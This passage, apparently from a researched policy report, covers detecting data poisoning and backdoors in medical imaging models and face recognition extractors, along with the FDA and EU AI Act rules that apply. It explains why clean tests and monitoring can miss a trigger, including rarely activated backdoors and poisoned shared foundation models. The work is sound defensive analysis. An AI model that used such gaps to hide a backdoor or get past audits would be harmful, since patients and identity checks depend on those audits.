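confirmed cases of the disease. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If an attack raises a group's rate from 15% to 30%, n is about 120. With 5% of patients having the disease, that means testing about 2,400 patients for each sample. A rise to only 20% would take about 900 confirmed cases per sample, while a rise to 40% would take fewer than 50.

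If the group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients, the hospital has to see 48,000 patients to find 2,400 from that group. Developers can avoid this by selecting confirmed cases from archives, though they should include ordinary cases as well as severe ones.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 17 independent comparisons, at least one would look significant by chance 58% of the time. A stricter significance level solves this but raises the number of cases needed from about 120 to about 220. The test set must also contain the groups that might be harmed. The external tests by Kulkarni and colleagues missed the damage to children because the test data lacked children.

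### Why clean tests can't find an unknown trigger

Even a large, perfectly labelled test set can miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model can give the same answers as a clean one on images without the trigger.

Testers can add candidate triggers, such as a bright square in the corner of an X-ray or sunglasses on a face, to correctly labelled images and count how many answers change. Each candidate needs only a few images, because a trigger that works on at least half of the images has at most about a one in 1,000 chance of changing none of ten answers. They should also try each candidate on a model they trust, because a patch over the lungs could change an unpoisoned model's answer too.

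However, testers cannot try every possible trigger. A 3 × 3 square of black or white pixels can have 512 patterns and fits in 49,284 positions on an X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes about 25 million candidates. With 256 shades of grey, there are about 5 × 10²¹ patterns for each position. Testers who find nothing have ruled out only the patterns they tried and perhaps similar ones. They also need to repeat the tests after fine-tuning, which can reactivate a hidden backdoor.

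Abtahi and colleagues recommend tracking where a model came from as the primary defence against poisoned foundation models, and adversarial testing at deployment as a secondary one. That order makes sense because a buyer can check a model's origin without guessing the trigger.

### Independent tests of face recognition

NIST regularly tests face recognition software from developers around the world. Grother (2026), in the NIST presentation *Face Recognition*, describes these tests as independent and "black box", meaning NIST runs the software without examining how it works. NIST keeps the test photographs from the developers, so someone who poisoned a developer's training set would have no easy way to alter the test as well. Grother also stresses that the tests are not a certification.

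An independent test would expose poisoning that makes an extractor worse at recognising ordinary faces, such as widespread errors in identity labels. It could miss a backdoor because the test photographs are unlikely to contain the trigger. New participants in NIST's search tests must now first show a minimum accuracy at comparing two faces (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). This requirement probably wouldn't keep out a backdoored extractor, since those Le Roux and colleagues built recognised ordinary faces almost as well as unpoisoned ones. A buyer should confirm that the vendor has supplied the version NIST tested, for example by comparing hashes.

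Error rates by group can reveal damage that doesn't show up in an average. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* summarises how each algorithm's errors vary by age, sex and race when it compares two faces. For database searches, NIST reports false alarms and misses by sex and region of birth.

These differences can be large without any attack. In Grother's results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold, photographs of two different men aged 20 to 35 matched about once in 24,000 comparisons if both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that such gaps persisted in September 2026. A large gap is therefore poor evidence of poisoning, but a sudden increase in false matches for one group between two versions of the same software would deserve investigation.

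A bank or border agency could run its own test with relatively few people, even though error rates are low. At a false match rate of one in 24,000, 240,000 comparisons would produce ten false matches on average. Comparing each of 700 people with all the others gives about 245,000 comparisons, although those that share a person aren't independent.

### Inspecting enrolment photographs

Staff can inspect enrolment photographs for unusual glasses, stickers or patterns, but they may miss a faint pattern added to an uploaded file. As with morphs, taking the photograph with the organisation's own camera is safer.

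Grother explains that morph detectors given only the submitted photograph can recognise morphs made by a program whose output they were trained on, but do not generalise to new methods. Detectors that are also given a live photograph generalise better because they can use information about identity.

An operator can also compare the faces in the enrolment database with one another. Grother attributes high similarity scores between supposedly different people in a database of 12 million police photographs to twins, siblings and people enrolled under two identities. Two accomplices who had enrolled with the same working trigger should also produce a high score. A single accomplice would not be found this way, because no other enrolled face would carry the trigger.

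### Local acceptance tests

A hospital can test a new model on its own patients before doctors rely on it. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a "shadow mode", in which the software analyses current X-rays but doctors can't see its answers. The hospital then compares those answers with the radiologists' reports, which the software can't have influenced.

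The choice of X-rays affects which errors an audit can find. The college describes two audits of software that detects a collapsed lung. The simpler one checks only the X-rays that the software flagged. It shows how many alarms are correct but can't find a collapsed lung that the software missed, so a model poisoned to miss disease could pass. The more thorough audit also searches the radiologists' reports for collapsed lungs that the software didn't flag.

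*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals adjust a model's threshold to suit their patients when local tests show a need. A lower threshold could hide the effect of flipped labels, so if a hospital or patient group needs an unusually low threshold, the hospital should find out why.

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends a limited trial between offline testing and full deployment. A trial also limits how many patients a poisoned model can harm if the earlier tests missed the poisoning.

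### Comparing versions and vendors

Testing the old and new versions of a model on the same patients requires fewer cases than testing them on two separate samples. Suppose the new version misses 17% of sick patients whom the old version catches, and the old version misses 2% whom the new version catches. The false negative rate has then risen by 15 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting that rise requires about 64 confirmed cases if both versions are tested on the same patients, compared with 120 in each of two separate samples.

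Two versions of a model may disagree for innocent reasons. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit that compared software for measuring lung nodules before and after an update. On the same scans, the two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. For about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change their follow-up. In another case, the AI's recall rate tripled to nearly 50% after an update to the mammography system, although the AI itself had not been updated.

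Comparing two versions of a model can expose poisoning that entered between them, but not poisoning that affects both. A model from another vendor can help in that case if its developers used different training data. Abtahi and colleagues propose using MEDLEY, which runs several different models on each case and shows doctors where they disagree. For a poisoned pneumonia model, they suggest comparing the current version with the previous two and with other vendors' models.

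The hospital would first measure how often the models normally disagree. It would then check whether disagreements rise in one patient group, change suddenly over time or cluster around one kind of decision. If different models agree with one another but differ from older versions, Abtahi and colleagues consider a legitimate change in medicine or practice more likely. If one vendor's model differs from all the others, they would suspect that model.

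The MEDLEY paper describes its configurations as unvalidated. It doesn't measure how much computing they need, how many false alarms they raise or how much extra work they create for doctors, and it leaves open how reliably staff could tell poisoning from other causes of disagreement.

A hospital should count disagreements between two models separately for each group, as the earlier example of 10,000 X-rays from a targeted group shows. Suppose the models normally disagree on 4% of X-rays, or 400 a year in this group. The attack adds 125 missed cases, and the second model finds them all, so disagreements rise to 525. Chance variation is about 20, so the rise would be clear. But if the group makes up 5% of the hospital's X-rays and the hospital counts only the total, disagreements rise from 8,000 to 8,125. Chance variation in the total is about 90, so the same attack could go unnoticed.

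MEDLEY would be less useful against a backdoor that an attacker rarely activates, since one triggered scan adds one disagreement to thousands. Two models built on the same poisoned foundation model might also make the same mistake and so not disagree.

### Following up patients

Later information about the patient is often the best check on a model's answer. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends regular audits against pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible, and otherwise against the radiologist's report or follow-up scans. These results can expose flipped labels even if the original test set was poisoned, but for a slow-growing cancer they may take years to arrive.

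Biopsies alone undercount the cases the model misses, because patients it called healthy are less likely to have one. To correct for this, a hospital can have a radiologist reread a random sample of X-rays that the model classified as normal. In the example, if the model also raises false alarms for 10% of healthy patients, 500 such X-rays would include about four missed cases before the attack and about 11 after it. The radiologist would need to read them without seeing the model's answer.

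The college also suggests tracking how often the software and radiologists disagree. In its example, a rise from 3% to 8% over two audits leads to a closer review. Each audit needs about 325 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size.

High error rates in small groups need careful interpretation. DI Europe's *AI after deployment* describes a study presented at a 2026 radiology congress that found false negative rates of 70 to 100% in some patient subgroups. The speaker presented this as a gap between pre-release tests and performance in clinical practice, not as an attack. The subgroups were also small. If a model misses all five sick patients in a subgroup, its true false negative rate there could still be just under 50%.

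According to AHRA, an association for medical imaging managers, the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares a site's AI performance with that of its peers nationally. The comparison could expose a model that one hospital had retrained on poisoned data. It would be less likely to expose poisoning by a vendor or its supplier, because every hospital using that product would have similarly poor results.

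### Going back to an earlier version

A hospital that suspects poisoning should be able to stop using the model immediately. The Royal College of Radiologists lists temporary suspension pending review as a possible response to falling performance. It also recommends keeping an inventory that records each product's current version and installation date.

Going back to the previous version of a model helps only if that version predates the poisoning. Developers should therefore keep several older versions with their thresholds, hashes and lists of training data, so that they can use the log of label changes to identify the last clean version. If the hospital also records which version produced each result, it can find the patients whose images need another look.

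Switching a model off can also slow down the staff who rely on it. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes software at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, that outlines arteries in the head and neck. When it failed to produce an outline, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to finish the job, compared with 19 when it worked.

An operator that replaces a face extractor has to recompute every stored embedding, because embeddings from different extractors generally aren't comparable. It can do this only if it has kept the enrolment photographs. It should also review the people who enrolled while the poisoned extractor was in use, since an accomplice could be among them.

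### How often hospitals test and monitor imaging AI

The most detailed figures on imaging AI come from the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), but the survey itself dates from 2022. Of 491 respondents at US hospitals, 44% used AI for medical imaging. Those with FDA-cleared products answered questions about their checks:

| Practice | For all tools | For some tools | For none | Not sure |
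|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received information about training and validation data | 34% | 20% | 13% | 23% |
| Tested on images from their own patients | 26% | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Ran a pilot before wider use | 26% | 17% | 27% | 20% |

Once the products were in use, 31% monitored them at set intervals, 34% did so periodically or when problems arose, and 23% did not monitor them. The Pew Charitable Trusts notes that these practices have changed significantly since 2022.

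More recent evidence is thinner. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe in 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Most of the radiologists' AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. They most often monitored the AI by comparing its results with radiology reports by hand, and the main obstacles to monitoring were a lack of resources and uncertainty about how to do it. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

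Surveys of health care AI in general give higher figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports a study in which 61% of hospitals that used AI or predictive models checked accuracy on their own data and 44% checked for bias. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* found that 92% of organisations evaluated third-party AI tools before deployment, but it covers only 25 health system executives. Some organisations ran formal tests and others only limited pilots, so the 92% doesn't show how many would find a higher false negative rate in one group of patients.

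The Mayo Clinic monitors its software much more closely. Cook and colleagues describe 17 imaging algorithms that were developed there and together run more than 10,000 times a week. Automated alerts report technical failures every day, staff review charts of usage and image characteristics every week, and each algorithm has an annual review. This monitoring began in earnest in 2024, although the team has existed since 2019.

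In two cases, the weekly charts showed that an algorithm had stopped running. In one, a change to the description of a scan series had prevented the images from reaching the software. A poisoned model would probably run normally on ordinary images, so checks on failures and image characteristics would show nothing unusual. Specialists' corrections to the software's outlines would be more informative, because they record its mistakes. The Mayo Clinic uses these corrections to investigate errors in three of the 17 algorithms.

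## What medical device and biometric rules require

Few rules require a developer or hospital to look for poisoned training data. The most detailed US advice on poisoning in medical AI was still a draft in October 2026, and the European Union's explicit requirement to guard against it does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Rules on facial recognition mostly concern accuracy and spoofing.

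### What binds a device maker in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", roughly those that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their makers must show the FDA how they will find and fix security weaknesses and supply updates, and must list the software components. The section does not mention training data. Other regulations require makers to have a quality system and to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Flipped labels in the training data could lead to such a report, but only after someone traced a patient's harm to the software.

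FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets these duties. Guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to an agency statement quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens. A company may satisfy the law in another way, but it then has to persuade the reviewer that it has done so. The current security guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), replaced a June 2025 version. According to 24x7, it covers the duties in section 524B and recommends what a company should include in its application.

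### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

In January 2025 the FDA published separate draft guidance, marked "Not for Implementation", for devices that use AI. It put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. It then made the document a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

In the draft, the FDA describes data poisoning as the deliberate injection of "inauthentic or maliciously modified data". It suggests that device makers authenticate and clean their data, look for anomalies, check hashes and consider adversarial training (training a model on deliberately altered inputs). Researchers developed adversarial training mainly to counter evasion, so the other suggestions are probably more useful against poisoning.

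The FDA proposes secure multi-party computation to counter forged data that bias a model. This method lets several organisations train a model together without revealing their data to one another. It protects patients' privacy but could make poisoning harder to find because, as with federated learning, the partners can't inspect one another's labels.

The draft calls for at least two security tests, neither of which checks whether a model contains a backdoor. In fuzz testing, testers feed the software malformed inputs to see whether it fails. In penetration testing, they try to break in, which might reveal how an outsider could reach the training data but doesn't address an insider who already has permission to edit labels.

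The FDA's recommendations on data management would do more to expose poisoning. A developer should name the hospitals that supplied the data, describe who labelled the images and whether they worked independently, and explain how it corrects wrong labels. It should also control dataset versions and keep the test data away from the people who build the model. The test data should generally come from other hospitals, and the FDA suggests three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

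The FDA also wants results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment. However, a developer that makes no specific claim about a group needs to include only "reasonable numbers" of its patients, which can be too few for a statistically reliable result. Suppose a study includes 15 patients with pneumonia from a targeted group. If the model's false negative rate is 15%, it misses five or more of them about 6% of the time. If an attack has doubled the rate to 30%, it misses five or more only about 48% of the time, so a study that treated five misses as a warning sign would often fail to detect the attack.

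The FDA generally does not require applications for 510(k) clearance, the route for devices similar to an existing product, to include a plan for monitoring the device after release. It can require such a plan for a new type of device or as a condition of approving a high-risk device.

FDA reviewers may already be asking about poisoning. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning and about products whose only connection is a USB port. The firm advises device companies and gives no figures, so its account is suggestive at best. The firm also describes CR515:2025, a report from the standards body AAMI that lists 15 types of threat to devices that use machine learning, including poisoning. The FDA recognises the report, so developers can refer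 to it in their threat analysis while the agency's own guidance is still a draft.

### Retraining without a new application

A company can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan describes future changes to the model and how the company will assess them. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025. A company with an authorised plan can release improved versions sooner, as long as it makes the changes exactly as planned (Ballard Spahr, 2025).

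Retraining can introduce poisoned images and labels. If a predetermined change control plan covers the retraining, the FDA does not review each new version before release, so the checks in the plan have to catch any poisoned cases. A minimum overall accuracy would not be enough. A stronger plan would require a signed list of the new data, a fixed test for each patient group and a comparison with the previous version.

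### Voluntary advice for hospitals

Two sets of non-binding sector guidance fill part of the gap. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, which brings together US health organisations and government agencies, previewed its guidance on AI security in November 2025. The preview covers staff education, security operations, governance, medical device design and risks from outside suppliers. It recommends that hospitals prepare for model poisoning incidents, including by keeping verifiable backups of their models.

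The American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine published security guidelines for radiology staff and archive administrators in 2025. Reza Forghani, a co-author who helped present the guidelines at the society's 2026 meeting, warned about stolen passwords and about loading files from USB drives and patient discs without a rigorous check, Healthcare in Europe reports. These precautions protect the archive better against outsiders than against an employee who changes a label.

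### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, and two of its articles are directly relevant to poisoning. Article 10 requires suitable practices for managing training, validation and test data, including their origin, collection, labelling and cleaning. The data must be representative enough for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. A flipped label is an error whether or not it was deliberate, so Article 10 covers it even if nobody can prove an attack.

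Article 15 requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". It also covers tampering with pretrained components, which would include a backdoor in a foundation model or a face extractor. Providers must also record where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what security measures they took.

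Abtahi and colleagues write that the AI Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation lack specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical AI. They are right about the wording. Article 15 of the AI Act requires measures against poisoning but does not prescribe a test, an attack success rate or a number of candidate triggers. Legislators could have been more specific, since Article 55 requires documented adversarial testing, but only from providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

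The claim is misleading if it suggests that the Act ignores poisoning. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against performance metrics chosen in advance, and a provider that relies on a poisoning detector would presumably need some evidence that the detector works. How much evidence is enough depends largely on technical standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the delay in preparing those standards as a reason for amending the Act.

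### Which systems the Act covers, and when

The amendments took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The table combines the new dates with the Act's own categories.

| System | High-risk? | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that needs outside assessment under device law | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Police search for an unknown face | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
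| Face check that only confirms a claimed identity | Generally no | Not applicable |
| High-risk system already on the market by its date | Yes | After a significant design change |
| Existing high-risk system meant for public authorities | Yes | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Most software that helps to diagnose disease needs outside assessment under the Medical Device Regulation, so it will have to comply with both that regulation and the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the final text of the omnibus moved only the machinery law to a part of the Act under which few of its duties apply directly. The European Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws, including the one on devices. A device maker can still include the AI Act's quality procedures in its existing quality system, and under certain conditions, assessment bodies approved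 under device law may check AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

The European Commission may also lift a requirement of the AI Act where product law gives equivalent protection. That could weaken Article 15 for X-ray software if the Commission interpreted equivalence loosely, because the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to consider information security but does not mention poisoned training data. As a safeguard, the European Union requires any such change to leave the level of protection unchanged.

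The exemption for existing products could last for years. According to Cuatrecasas, a company may keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant design change. If it doesn't, a company could keep retraining an old X-ray model on new cases without meeting Article 10. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which would cover police searches and perhaps software in some public hospitals.

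PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists uses "involving biometrics" as high-risk, but the Act's annex is narrower. It covers remote identification and excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. Its entry on border control also excludes the verification of travel documents. Articles 10 and 15 therefore generally don't apply to a bank's liveness check or a passport gate, although poisoning a liveness check and using an accomplice's passport are among the more practical ways to exploit face recognition.

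The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers part of this gap. Its main duties apply from December 2027 to products with digital elements, and it lists biometric readers among the "important" ones. A high-risk AI system that meets the Act's security requirements also counts as meeting those of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. Medical devices fall outside the Act, so makers of X-ray software can't meet Article 15 this way.

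### Accuracy and spoofing rules for face recognition

The best-known international standards for biometric systems apply to the finished product. ISO/IEC 19795 describes how to measure recognition errors, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test whether a system rejects masks, printed photographs and other fakes. A laboratory can follow both without seeing the training images, and neither test would reveal a backdoor unless a test face happened to contain the trigger.

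NIST's digital identity guidelines, *SP 800-63-4* (2025), address training data more directly. They apply to US government online services and require organisations that use machine learning to describe their training data, training methods, update frequency and test results to those who rely on their systems. A buyer could learn from this that an extractor was trained on a copy of MS-Celeb-1M, but not whether someone had altered that copy.

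Rules on police use of face recognition vary across the US. Virginia lets police use only software that NIST has evaluated and that had a true positive rate of at least 98% on a relevant dataset, with little variation between demographic groups. Like NIST's own accuracy threshold, this requirement would exclude an extractor damaged by widespread label errors, but probably not one with a backdoor.

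Federal agencies have broader duties under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in 2025. Before using "high-impact" AI, which can include searches for faces in public places, they must test it under realistic conditions and assess whether its data suit the purpose. They must also monitor it afterwards, although officials can grant waivers. The memorandum doesn't prescribe a test for backdoors.

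The EU's rules for police and border agencies will focus on how staff use a match. Once the high-risk duties apply, two trained people must separately confirm a remote identification before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law exempts the police or border service. This check could catch a backdoor match more easily than an ordinary false match, because ordinary errors tend to match people who look alike, while two strangers who match because they wear the same trigger may look nothing like each other.

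A public buyer can ask for more in a contract than the law requires. It could demand a signed list of the training data, the hash of the version that NIST tested, notice before any retraining, and the right to run the extractor alongside another supplier's. These terms would probably guard against poisoned data better than a stricter accuracy threshold would.

### Whether privacy law delays detection

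Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law helps attackers stay hidden. To find a coordinated attack, investigators may have to compare records from many patients and hospitals. The US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restrict such comparisons. As the paper describes it, a hospital needs evidence to justify an investigation but can get that evidence only by investigating.

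The argument is strongest for the paper's scenario of fake patient visits. Each visit looks legitimate and the bills are accurate, so only comparing identifiable people across clinics might reveal the pattern. A hospital that treated some patients as suspicious could also break anti-discrimination laws.

Privacy rules are less of an obstacle to checking X-rays for flipped labels. An auditor needs the labels, the ages and the edit log, but no names, to notice that one account changed 120 pneumonia labels in one age group. HIPAA lets a hospital use patient data for its own quality assessment without asking each patient, and its security rule requires hospitals to regularly review records of system activity, such as audit logs. Hospitals may also give patient information to the maker of an FDA-regulated product for work on the product's safety or quality.

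Under HIPAA, one hospital can generally give another identifiable records for quality work only if both have treated the patient. They can also exchange de-identified data, or a limited data set without names under a written agreement. But with de-identified data, investigators may lose the link to the original report that would settle whether a label is wrong.

Abtahi and colleagues write that the GDPR requires explicit consent for automated pattern analysis with legal or similarly significant effects. This overstates the obstacle for an audit of training data, which makes no decision about any patient. Consent is also only one of several grounds for using health data. Another is the public interest in safe health care and medical devices, where EU or national law provides for it. Abtahi and colleagues mention both this ground and legitimate security interests, and describe the difficulties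 as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". But public hospitals generally can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so they may need a different legal basis from private hospitals.

The amended AI Act removes one possible obstacle to measuring a model's errors by race. Its new Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data, such as a patient's race, to detect and correct harmful bias when this is strictly necessary and other data would not do. Developers must protect the data and delete them afterwards. The article addresses bias rather than security, but measuring false negatives by race would also expose labels that someone had flipped for one racial group. Article 4a permits this analysis but does not require it.

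Hospitals can often investigate together without exchanging images. Ten hospitals with three confirmed cases each could add up their cases and misses, reaching the 30 cases that gave a fairly reliable warning in the earlier example. Counts as small as three might identify a patient, so the hospitals could use secure multi-party computation to reveal only the totals. The totals would show that something was wrong, but someone would still have to examine records to find out who had changed the labels.

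The European Health Data Space, which is to connect health data across the EU's 27 member states, will test these arrangements on a much larger scale. Abtahi and colleagues expect its privacy protections to delay detection of poisoning by 12 to 24 months, but they do not compare this with detection under looser rules. They also suggest that differences between countries' models could reveal an attack confined to one country. They urge the European Commission to include security requirements in the implementing measures, which it must adopt by March 2027.

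The GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. This limits what a thief can steal, but it can also make it harder for a face recognition system to recover from poisoning. An operator that has deleted its enrolment photographs can't recompute the embeddings after it replaces a poisoned extractor, so it has to ask everyone to enrol again. The operator could make recovery easier by keeping the photographs in separate, encrypted storage for a fixed period, if it can show that it needs them for security.
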